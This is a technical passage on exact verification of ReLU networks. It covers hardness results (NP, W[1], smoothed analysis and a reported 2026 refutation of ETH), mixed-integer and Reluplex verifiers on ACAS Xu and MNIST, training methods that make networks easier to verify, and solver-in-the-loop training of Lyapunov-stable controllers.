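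Some controllers have only a few inputs, such as positions and speeds, and this method suits them if they are also shallow. Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs. The usual specification lets every pixel change independently, so it covers a box with as many dimensions as there are pixels, even if natural images lie near a surface of much lower dimension, as researchers often assume. A narrower specification can have fewer dimensions. If the only allowed change is to add the same amount of brightness to every pixel, the input set is a line segment, and the verification problem has one input however large the image is.

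### Fixed-parameter tractability

Listing the pieces of a network with one hidden layer takes roughly nᵈ steps. This is polynomial for any fixed d, but the exponent grows with each extra input. A better algorithm would take f(d)·nᶜ steps, where f can be any function and c does not depend on d. A problem that has such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, 2ᵈ·n² is about a billion steps, while nᵈ is 10³⁰.

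Some questions about networks are fixed-parameter tractable, such as whether a network with a single hidden layer ever gives the same outputs for two different inputs. Froese and colleagues cite an algorithm for this that takes (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial number of steps, where d is the input dimension. For d = 5, (d + 1)ᵈ is only 7,776.

Verification probably has no FPT algorithm with the number of inputs as the parameter. Froese and colleagues prove that it is W[1]-hard in that parameter, meaning that an FPT algorithm for it would also give one for finding cliques, which are sets of nodes in a graph where every pair is joined by an edge. Trying every set of k nodes in a graph of n nodes takes about nᵏ steps, and most researchers believe that no algorithm can keep k out of the exponent of n.

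Their proof turns a clique problem into a network with very few inputs. The graph's nodes have k colours, and the question is whether it contains a clique with one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a node. To make this work, the construction gives each node a whole number as its code, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have codes with the same sum. Suppose there are three colours and six nodes:

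- the red nodes have codes 1 and 2;
- the green nodes have codes 4 and 8;
- the blue nodes have codes 13 and 21.

The network's output is a sum of narrow spikes, each 1 high and built from three ReLUs. Each input has spikes that extend 1/8 to either side of every code of its colour. Each edge has a spike that extends 1/4 to either side of the sum of its two codes. If edges join nodes 1, 4 and 13 to one another, the input (1, 4, 13) reaches the top of three node spikes and three edge spikes, so the output is 6.

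If the graph has no three-coloured clique, the output never exceeds 5. The three inputs and three pairs each contribute at most 1, so an output above 5 needs a positive contribution from all six. Each input must then lie within 1/8 of some node's code, so the sum of any two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of those two nodes' codes. Only the spike for the edge between the two nodes is positive there, so all three edges must exist. The specification "the output never exceeds 5.5" is therefore true exactly when the graph has no such clique.

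In the 3-SAT network, a formula with more variables needs more inputs. Here, a graph with a million nodes in three colours still needs only three inputs, because extra nodes and edges only add ReLUs to the hidden layer. A verifier that took f(d)·Nᶜ steps, where N is the length of the network's description, would therefore find cliques in f(k) times a fixed polynomial number of steps.

Verifying deeper networks is harder still. Complexity theorists sort such problems into a sequence of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, defined by how many large "and" or "or" gates a signal may have to pass through in a logic circuit. A ReLU layer can imitate one level of these gates, and Froese and colleagues show that verifying a network with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs. Even if someone unexpectedly found an FPT algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, it might not extend to networks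 with two.

The problem remains hard when all the biases are zero, so again a smaller input set is no easier in the worst case. Approximating the maximum within any fixed factor is also W[h]-hard.

This hardness matters little for a shallow controller with three or four inputs, because nᵈ is still manageable. It matters more for networks with perhaps 10 to 30 inputs, where listing the pieces takes far too long and an FPT algorithm could have made exact verification routine. Practical verifiers don't list every piece, since one bound can verify many at once, but nobody has proved that this always works.

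### Noise in the weights

Another hope is that the hardness is fragile. The 3-SAT network depends on exact weights, and small errors in them might make it easy to verify. Training adds randomness, so perhaps it almost never produces hard networks of this kind.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, similarly takes exponential time on certain specially built problems but is fast in practice. Spielman and Teng explained why in 2004 with a technique called smoothed analysis. It lets an adversary choose the worst problem they can find, adds a little random noise to every number in it, and averages the running time over the noise alone. For the simplex method, this average is polynomial whatever problem the adversary chooses.

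Soltanalian proved, under a widely believed assumption, that exact verification does not become easy in this sense. His model adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias but leaves the specification unchanged. The noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, while the original weights lie between −1 and 1. No exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network unless NP lies in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most computer scientists believe that BPP does not contain all of NP.

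The proof reuses the four-ReLU network, but only for the two kinds of formula in Håstad's theorem: those that are satisfiable and those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. For a formula with 6,000 clauses, the network's maximum is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 otherwise. Soltanalian sets the threshold halfway, at 1,900, so the noise has to move the maximum by at least 100 to change the right answer.

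The network has about 84,000 weights and biases, so the total disturbance could be large even though each change is tiny. Soltanalian bounds how much each weight or bias can affect the output anywhere in the input box and adds up the effects. For 6,000 clauses, the noise moves the output by at most about 54 on average, well below the margin of 100. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the margin is larger than this average disturbance at every size. Noise is less likely to change the answer for a longer formula, because the random changes average out. With m clauses, the chance is at most e^(−m/8), which is 0.03 per cent for 64 clauses and negligible for 6,000.

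This would not work with arbitrary 3-SAT formulas. If the best assignment leaves a single clause false, the maximum is only 1/3 lower than for a satisfiable formula. The margin is then 1/6 however long the formula is, but the bound on the disturbance grows with the number of clauses and passes 1/6 at about 20.

A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm builds the network for a formula, adds noise, runs the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time, and answers "satisfiable" if the verifier finds a violation. It can err because the noise changes the answer, the verifier runs out of time, or the computer can only approximate Gaussian noise. The total probability of error is below 3 per cent.

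The theorem's main limit is that an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added. Trained networks are not produced this way, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical ones are hard to verify. With the constants in the proof, the argument also stops working when the noise reaches a little under twice the stated level, so it does not settle what larger noise would do.

The theorem shows that random weights alone do not make hard cases disappear. It also shows that a clear safety margin does not always make verification easy, since these networks are hard to verify even though their maximum is at least 5 per cent above or below the threshold. If training makes networks easy to verify, it must do so in some more specific way, such as by leaving few unstable neurons.

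### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Trying every assignment of a 3-SAT formula with n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) cites a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. Later researchers lowered the base further, but it always stayed above some fixed number greater than 1.

In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which only excludes polynomial-time algorithms. Assuming ETH, researchers proved that many other known algorithms were close to the best possible.

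ETH is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found a faster algorithm on 16 October without human input, in a run that produced 14 million tokens. OpenAI announced its own model's proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Impagliazzo and Paturi have since agreed to study OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist. The mathematicians Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have also simplified the argument into an 18-page, self-contained proof, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

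Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. For n variables and m clauses, it is a polynomial in n + m multiplied by

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The algorithm works for k-SAT with any fixed k, where each clause has at most k literals, and it counts the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether there are any. The exponent is n times a factor that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any base above 1, even 1.001, the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 1.001ⁿ steps.

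The factor shrinks very slowly. If we ignore C and take logarithms to base 2, it is 1 at n = 65,536, about 0.66 at n = 2¹⁰⁰, and about 0.13 at n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to work out when the algorithm starts to do more than try every assignment. The version in the main text tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The version with the best running time, from an appendix, does the same for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store a formula that large, so OpenAI's algorithm is slower than the 1985 one on any formula that anyone will ever run.

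### Which verification results lose their support

The refutation matters more for theory. Some lower bounds on verification assumed ETH and others did not.

| Result | What it assumes | State of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No exact verifier runs in polynomial time on every network | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Random noise does not change this | NP is not contained in BPP | Open |
| No exact verifier takes f(d)·Nᶜ steps for d inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open |
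| No exact verifier takes f(d)·N^(o(d)) steps for d inputs | ETH | False |

The last row comes from Froese and colleagues, whose September 2026 version appeared a few weeks before the refutation. They had concluded that listing the linear pieces is essentially the best possible method. The notation o(d) stands for any power that grows more slowly than d, such as √d. With 16 inputs, an algorithm that takes N^√d steps would need N⁴ steps instead of N¹⁶. The refutation removed the only reason to rule out such an algorithm, which was ETH. The same applies to their bound on how the running time must grow with the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed.

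But the bound may still be true, since, as Computational Complexity points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The translation from cliques to networks also still holds, so a verifier that took N^√d steps would speed up clique-finding by a similar amount. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not by themselves provide that speedup.

NP-hardness does not depend on ETH. Cook notes that P versus NP remains open after the refutation, and that there is still no known polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

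The W[1]-hardness theorem also still holds, but it is evidence of hardness only if FPT and W[1] are different, and there is now less reason to believe that they are. ETH would have implied that they differ, and researchers can no longer use that argument. Nobody has proved directly that they differ, which would also prove P ≠ NP, or found an FPT algorithm for cliques, which would show that they are equal.

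Researchers still treat W[1]-hardness as a serious barrier. In *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (9 November 2026), Siam looked for small sets of variables such that fixing their values always leaves an easy formula, much as fixing the unstable neurons leaves an easy network. He used W[1]-hardness to show where his method could not extend. To bound the running time without relying on ETH, he showed that a much faster algorithm would solve 3-SAT with N variables in 2^(o(N/log N)) steps, which even the new algorithms do not achieve. Lower bounds for verification could perhaps be rebuilt on a weaker assumption of this kind, though the bounds might be weaker too.

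### Why faster k-SAT need not speed up verification

Even if the new algorithm worked at realistic sizes, it would not necessarily give a faster verifier, because using it would require first translating the network into clauses, which adds many variables.

In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 ReLUs, where every input feeds every ReLU, each ReLU sums 100 weighted inputs, which takes 99 additions. In logic, adding two 16-bit numbers takes one new variable for each bit of the sum and one for each carry, or 32 in all. The additions therefore need 3,168 variables per ReLU and 316,800 for the whole layer, not counting multiplications. A verifier that works on the network directly has to check at most 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns for the layer. To match even that crude search, the k-SAT algorithm would have to reduce the exponent from 316,800 to 100, a factor of more than 3,000.

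The comparison gets worse for larger layers. A fully connected layer with n inputs and n ReLUs has n² weights, so this translation needs at least n² variables. To beat a search over 2ⁿ patterns, the new algorithm would have to shrink the exponent by more than a factor of n, but its reduction factor grows more slowly than √(log n). Another translation might use fewer variables, so this does not rule out a benefit.

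If each ReLU has only a few incoming connections, as in the four-ReLU construction, and all the numbers have a fixed number of digits, the translation multiplies the number of variables by only a constant. For these sparse networks, the new algorithm does give a verifier whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of ReLUs. But it would only start to help at sizes like those Szeider calculated.

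Other NP problems have the same difficulty. Fortnow gives the example of Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. Deciding whether inputs of 0 or 1 can bring a neuron's weighted sum to a particular value is the same problem. The best algorithm for a list of n numbers still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, because turning the arithmetic into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the new method to help. Speeding up every NP problem this way would require a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(n^(o(1))) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, such as n^0.01. The new algorithms are much slower than that.

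## Digit classifiers checked exactly by integer programming

These theorems don't give the running time of an exact verifier on a particular trained network. Katz and colleagues published some of the first measurements in 2017, when they ran Reluplex on the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### Aircraft networks, 2017 and 2026

ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 small trained networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

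Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications. Two of them require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. The first four apply to nearly all the networks, and the other six apply to one network each.

Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programming. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times, and often needed to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs.

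Reluplex answered 166 queries in about ten days of computing, or 88 minutes per query on average, and timed out on five more. The same queries are now a standard benchmark. In the 2026 verification competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report, three verifiers settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each. One of them was a new program called Vibecheck, whose times on the six single-network specifications show how much has changed:

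| Specification | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 hours | 5.9 seconds | holds |
| 6 | 50 hours | 8.4 seconds | holds |
| 7 | timed out | 1.5 seconds | violated |
| 8 | 11 hours | 1.3 seconds | violated |
| 9 | 28 hours | 4.8 seconds | holds |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 4.6 seconds | holds |

Some of the improvement is due to hardware, since Vibecheck ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

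Exact checks after every training epoch are now practical for networks like these. At Reluplex's average speeds, ignoring its timeouts, checking the first four specifications on one network takes 3.6 hours, so repeating this after each of 200 epochs would take a month. At four seconds per query, the same 800 queries would take less than an hour. Both estimates assume that a half-trained network is about as easy to verify as a finished one, which neither set of measurements tested.

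### One yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron

Image classifiers have many more inputs. A picture from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier that was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex on small MNIST classifiers. It translates each query into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. It then passes the program to a general-purpose solver.

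Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and that x is known to lie between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The encoding adds one yes-or-no variable, a, which records whether the ReLU is on:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), a = 0 or 1

If a is 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x. If a is 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x then requires x ≤ 0. These are exactly the two cases of the ReLU. The rest of the network and the limits on the pixels are already linear. The solver searches for an allowed image on which some wrong label scores higher than the right one, or proves that none exists.

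The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. If that doesn't settle the question, it fixes one of these variables at 0 and then at 1, and continues by branch and bound. When a can be fractional, the two upper limits on y are equal at a = (x − l)/(u − l), which gives y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l), the triangle relaxation again. Loose bounds lead to more splitting because they make this relaxation less accurate. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows up to 0.5 if the bounds are −1 and 1, and up to 5 if they are −10 and 10.

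Tight bounds can also remove the yes-or-no variable. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and y = x. If u is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. For example, interval arithmetic bounds the output h of the earlier two-ReLU network by 2, and the triangle relaxation bounds it by 1. Suppose another ReLU takes 1.5 − h as its input. Under the interval bound, that input lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the encoding needs a yes-or-no variable. Under the triangle bound, which a linear program can compute, the input is at least 0.5, so the ReLU is always on and needs no variable.

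Running linear programs for every neuron would be slow, so Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still uncertain. They also compute the bounds separately for each image, over the small set of changes allowed to it. On one network, the full method took 3.5 seconds per image. It took 7.8 seconds without the interval step, and 4,598 seconds when one symmetric bound replaced the separate values of l and u.

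### The exact result and the number of unstable neurons

That network was small and convolutional, with 4,804 ReLUs, and was trained on a certified bound. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The verifier found a violating input for 4.38 per cent of the 10,000 test images and proved the rest robust. This was the first exact figure of its kind for an MNIST classifier. The best earlier bounds put the true error between 4.11 per cent, found by a PGD attack, and 5.82 per cent.

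The attack therefore missed 27 vulnerable images at this size of change. The gap was larger on a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 0.4, where PGD found violations for 39.22 per cent of the images and the exact verifier found them for 48.98 per cent, a difference of 976 images. This is better evidence for an exact training signal than the result at 0.1, although a stronger attack might have found some of the violations that PGD missed.

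The verification times depended much less on the size of the network than on how many of its neurons were unstable. These are averages per image for changes of up to 0.1:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
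| Two layers of 200, PGD attacks | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500, another certified bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The first two networks have the same design, but the one trained against attacks took 39 times as long to verify. This increase is far below the worst case in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), in which 425 more unstable neurons would multiply the search by 2⁴²⁵. The solver can also drop any wrong label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest. This removed an average of 6.6 of the nine wrong labels for the first network but only 3.1 for the second.

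This is how Tjeng and colleagues could verify a network with 107,496 ReLUs, taking an average of 15 seconds per image and timing out on only 0.31 per cent of images. The network classified CIFAR-10 pictures rather than digits, and it got 73 per cent of the unaltered test images wrong. Training on a loose certified bound had made it easy to verify but less accurate, so the result does not show that exact verification works on accurate networks of that size.

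### One training epoch with exact checks

MNIST has 60,000 training images. At 3.52 seconds per exact query, checking each image once would take 59 hours on the eight processor cores Tjeng and colleagues used, and 200 epochs would take 16 months. For the network trained against attacks, a single epoch would take 94 days. A network at the start of training may be even harder to verify, because training has not yet reduced its number of unstable neurons.

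These times are for finding any violation or proving that there is none. Finding the worst input would usually take longer.

For the easiest network, though, computing the neuron bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds, and solving the mixed-integer program took only 0.08. If the bounds were already available, an exact pass over the training set would take 80 minutes. So a network like this would benefit most from computing the bounds faster, for example on a graphics processor.

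### A loss term that keeps ReLUs stable

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, left the exact verifier out of training and changed the training so that exact checks afterwards would be quick. They trained against PGD attacks and added four measures, one after another. The results are for MNIST and changes of up to 0.1:

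| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Mean solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks only | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| + removal of weights below 0.001 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + removal of rarely needed ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + ReLU stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The penalty is L1 regularisation, which is based on the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights to zero. This and the removal of small weights leave fewer variables in the solver's constraints. The next measure replaces a ReLU with zero if it is active on fewer than a tenth of the training images, and with a linear unit if it is inactive on fewer than a tenth. The first row's solve time is not quite comparable with the others because it comes from 100 images with a limit of an hour each, while the other rows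 had a limit of two minutes.

The stability loss adds this term for each ReLU, multiplied by a small weight:

−tanh(1 + l·u)

The product l·u is negative when the ReLU is unstable and positive when both bounds have the same sign. With bounds of −1 and 1 the term is 0, and with bounds of 1 and 3 it is close to −1, its lowest value. Training therefore pushes the two bounds towards the same side of zero. A direct count of unstable ReLUs, like a yes-or-no verdict, would give gradient descent no direction. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which can make a stable ReLU look unstable but never the reverse. The method computes bounds on hidden neurons but no certified bound on the loss.

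For changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, this term made solving 4 to 13 times as fast and lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Giving the term more weight made solving 65 times as fast and left 16 per cent as many unstable ReLUs, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. A larger proportion of images was proved robust in every case, mainly because fewer queries ran out of time.

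The solve times exclude the 4 to 10 seconds the verifier took to compute bounds and build each problem. If this setup took about as long for both networks, including it reduces the thirteenfold speed-up at 0.1 to roughly twofold. An exact pass over the 60,000 training images would still take between three and seven days.

The method also worked less well on colour images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the stability loss raised the proportion of images proved robust from 7 to 20 per cent but reduced test accuracy from 51 to 40 per cent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs.

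### Later ways to make networks easy to verify

When a neuron is far from stable, for example with bounds of −3 and 3, the stability loss is almost flat, so its gradient barely changes the weights. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) instead penalises the distance to stability, which is the smaller of −l and u for an unstable neuron and zero for a stable one. With bounds of −3 and 3 the penalty is 3, and it falls steadily as either bound approaches zero. With bounds of −0.1 and 5 it is only 0.1, because a small shift would make the neuron stable.

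*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that uses no neuron bounds. For each training image, the method uses gradient steps like those of PGD to search the allowed set for a second image that makes the hidden neurons behave as differently as possible. The loss is lower when the network responds similarly to both images. The method needs only ordinary passes through the network, but it checks stability only at the images it samples, so neurons that seem stable during training may still be unstable.

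They trained MNIST networks for changes of up to 0.3 and verified them with alpha-beta-CROWN, allowing two minutes per image. These are the results for a network of about 170,000 parameters:

| Allowed change | Proved robust: stability loss | Proved robust: consistency | Mean time: stability loss | Mean time: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 97.0% | 3.6 s | 3.2 s |
| 0.2 | 71.8% | 91.8% | 39 s | 8.7 s |
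| 0.3 | 3.9% | 47.4% | 100 s | 64 s |

The comparison is probably unfair to the stability loss. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues proved 80.68 per cent of images robust at 0.3 with an older verifier and the same time limit. Their network had a test accuracy of 97.3 per cent, while the one in this comparison reached 99.2 per cent, which suggests that Liu and colleagues gave the stability term too little weight. Xiao and colleagues also removed small weights and unneeded ReLUs. When Liu and colleagues combined the two losses, 79 per cent of the images were provably robust at 0.3 and accuracy fell to 96.4 per cent. The newer loss has not clearly improved on the 2018 result, and both methods lose some accuracy in exchange for easier proofs.

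A benchmark tool called Relusplitter instead makes networks harder to verify. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the network still computes the same function. For instance, if a neuron's value z always lies between 1 and 3, it can be replaced by 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which always equals z but contains two unstable ReLUs. The difficulty of verification therefore depends partly on how a network represents its function, and some of it could in principle be removed without reducing accuracy. In the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 queries in the Relusplitter benchmark, which includes altered MNIST and ACAS Xu networks, but other verifiers solved fewer.

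### Digit classifiers in 2026

Exact verifiers now settle most queries on small MNIST networks within seconds or minutes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that about 1 per cent of its MNIST robustness queries timed out when alpha-beta-CROWN had 45 seconds for branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that six verifiers in the 2026 competition solved all 72 queries about an MNIST classifier joined to a second network that shears the digits.

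Some networks of this size are harder to verify. Another competition benchmark uses networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, trained in three ways on MNIST and two sets of colour images. With a deliberately short time limit, the best verifiers settled 152 of its 180 queries, and only 25 of those answers were proofs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, alpha-beta-CROWN could not prove any image robust at 0.3 on an MNIST network with 1.9 million parameters, whichever of four methods was used to train it.

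Mixed-integer programming is still used. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies robustness to changes in a few pixels, passes its hardest subproblems to a mixed-integer solver. On the smallest network in its tests, replacing that solver with alpha-beta-CROWN made verification ten times slower on average.

Checking every training image exactly is still slow. At the 3.2 seconds per image that Liu and colleagues measured for changes of 0.1, one pass over the MNIST training set takes 53 hours, hardly less than in Tjeng and colleagues' experiments. Fixed overhead may explain part of this, since alpha-beta-CROWN took 5.6 seconds even for trivial networks in the competition, and a training loop could keep the program running between queries. The loop could also verify similar images together. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that extends Tjeng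 and colleagues' encoding to a whole batch of images and then checks separately only those that may not be robust. Without such speedups, checking 1,000 images after each epoch would take 53 minutes each time, or about a week over 200 epochs.

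## Controllers and database indexes trained with a solver in the loop

Researchers have trained small controllers for systems such as pendulums and drones with a solver in the training loop. This is feasible because a controller needs only one or two proofs for a whole region of states, while an image classifier needs one for every training image. Researchers have also used this approach to train networks that look up records in a database. Most of this work uses counterexample-guided training, in which the network trains on counterexamples that the solver finds.

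### A Lyapunov function in one dimension

A controller takes the state of a physical system, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and outputs an action, such as a torque. The usual aim is stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state from every starting state in some region. Simulations can test only a finite number of starting states, each for a limited time.

A Lyapunov function V reduces this question about endless motion to one about single steps. It gives each state a number, much like an energy, which must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If V falls by at least a fixed percentage at each step, it shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the target.

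Suppose the state is a single number x, the target is 0, and x grows by half at each step if nothing acts on it. The controller pushes back with strength k, but its motor cannot change x by more than 1 per step:

next x = 1.5x − clamp(kx)

Here clamp(kx) is kx limited to the range from −1 to 1. For V we can use |x|, which the two-ReLU network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes. The specification requires |next x| to be smaller than |x| for every nonzero x from −1.5 to 1.5. With k = 1, a system that starts at 1.5 moves to 1.25, then to 0.875, and then halves its distance from the target at every step. From 2.5, however, it moves to at least 2.75 whatever k is, because the motor is too weak. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system reaches the target.

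For realistic systems nobody knows a suitable V in advance, so training has to find V as well as the controller.

### The loop step by step

For a controller, a counterexample is a state in the region where one of the conditions on V fails. The loop adds each counterexample the solver finds to the sampled states used to train the controller and V, and stops when the solver proves that none remain.

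In the example, suppose k starts at 0.4. The next x is then 1.1x, so V rises everywhere, and the solver might return x = 1.5. Training on that state raises k, and a large step might raise it to 3. The system then moves from 1.5 to 1.25, as it should, but the controller overshoots near the target. The solver returns x = 0.3, from which the system jumps to −0.45. Training on both stored states lowers k to, say, 2, and the solver proves the specification, which holds for every k between 0.5 and 2.5. The stored state at 1.5 keeps training from lowering k too far.

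The solver affects the weights only through the states it adds, and training can take thousands of ordinary gradient steps between two calls.

### A logic solver for four small systems

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) used this loop with dReal, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be satisfied). Their controllers were linear, and V was a two-layer neural network. They treated time as continuous, so V had to have a negative rate of change along the system's motion, rather than fall from step to step. Computing that rate requires V to be smooth, so they used tanh, which is smooth, instead of ReLU.

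At each call, dReal receives the negated conditions and searches for a state where V is not positive or not falling. The training loss at a state is the amount by which V is below zero there, plus the rate at which V is rising. A separate term penalises any nonzero value of V at the target. The conditions define the loss, so a counterexample needs no label. Gradient descent on the average loss then updates the controller and V together.

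dReal decides such formulas only up to a chosen tolerance δ, which Chang and colleagues set to 0.01. If it answers that no violating state exists, the answer is correct. If it returns a state, that state is certain only to violate a slightly stricter version of the conditions, so it may be a false alarm. False alarms can't lead to a wrong proof. But they do use up solver calls, and they contribute nothing to the loss, because the real conditions hold there. So dReal can fail to prove a specification that is true by only a tiny margin, which an exact verifier would eventually prove.

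Tolerances also cause trouble near the target, where V and its rate of change both approach zero. Chang and colleagues therefore left out a small ball around it. They set the ball's radius at 0.2 in a region of radius 6 for a pendulum, but at 0.1 in a region of radius only 0.5 for a two-link robot. For that robot and for a model of a landing aircraft, they also relaxed the conditions slightly at the end to avoid numerical problems in dReal. These exceptions make the results a little weaker than full proofs of stability.

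The paper gives these times without a unit, but they are presumably in seconds:

| System | State variables | Training | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Two-link robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 |
| Landing aircraft | 6 | 1,455 | 51 |

The solver took between 0.5 and 7 per cent of the total time, so it was hardly a bottleneck here. Chang and colleagues do not report how many times they called it, but no call for the pendulum can have taken longer than 0.6 seconds. The regions of attraction were 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard controller designed from a linear approximation of the system.

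### Mixed-integer programs for drones

In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) made the controller a neural network as well, and trained a third network to imitate the system's physics. All three networks used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. This makes one step of the system piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer program can describe it exactly, as it can a digit classifier.

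If V is a piecewise-linear network that equals zero at the target, it usually slopes through zero there, which makes it negative on one side. Dai and colleagues added a weighted sum of absolute distances from the target, which is positive in every direction. For example, if the target is x = 0 and the network's slope is 0.3, the network outputs −0.03 at x = −0.1, and adding |x| raises this to 0.07.

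They solved two programs in each round. One finds the state where V is furthest from being positive, and the other finds the state where V is furthest from decreasing fast enough. If both maximum violations are zero, up to a solver tolerance of around one millionth, the conditions hold throughout the region. Otherwise the solver has found the worst violation, and Dai and colleagues compared two ways of using it to update the weights.

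One way was the usual loop, in which they added the worst state and other violating states the solver had found during its search to the samples, and trained on all of them. The other way was to follow the gradient of the maximum violation itself. After solving a program, they fixed its yes-or-no variables at their optimal values and kept only the constraints that hold with equality. This leaves a set of linear equations whose solution is an explicit formula in the weights, which ordinary backpropagation can differentiate. The training signal is fully exact because every weight update uses the true worst case.

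Dai and colleagues' formula also works in a case that Danskin's theorem does not cover. The theorem requires the loss to be smooth in the weights at the worst input, but piecewise-linear functions often reach their maximum at a kink. In the one-dimensional example with k = 3, the worst positive x is 1/3, where the motor reaches its limit. If we hold x at 1/3, lowering k reduces the violation at a rate of 0.33, while raising k has no effect. But the worst x moves as k changes, and the true slope of the worst-case violation is 0.28 in both directions. The formula gives this slope because it lets x move with the kink. It still fails when a tiny change in the weights would alter which constraints hold with equality, as can happen when several states tie for worst.

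Their average training times, on an ordinary processor, were:

| System | State variables | Neurons (physics, controller, V) | Stored counterexamples | Gradient of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 10, 4, 16 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 14, 10, 24 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 20, 24, 36 | unfinished after 5 days | 65.7 h |

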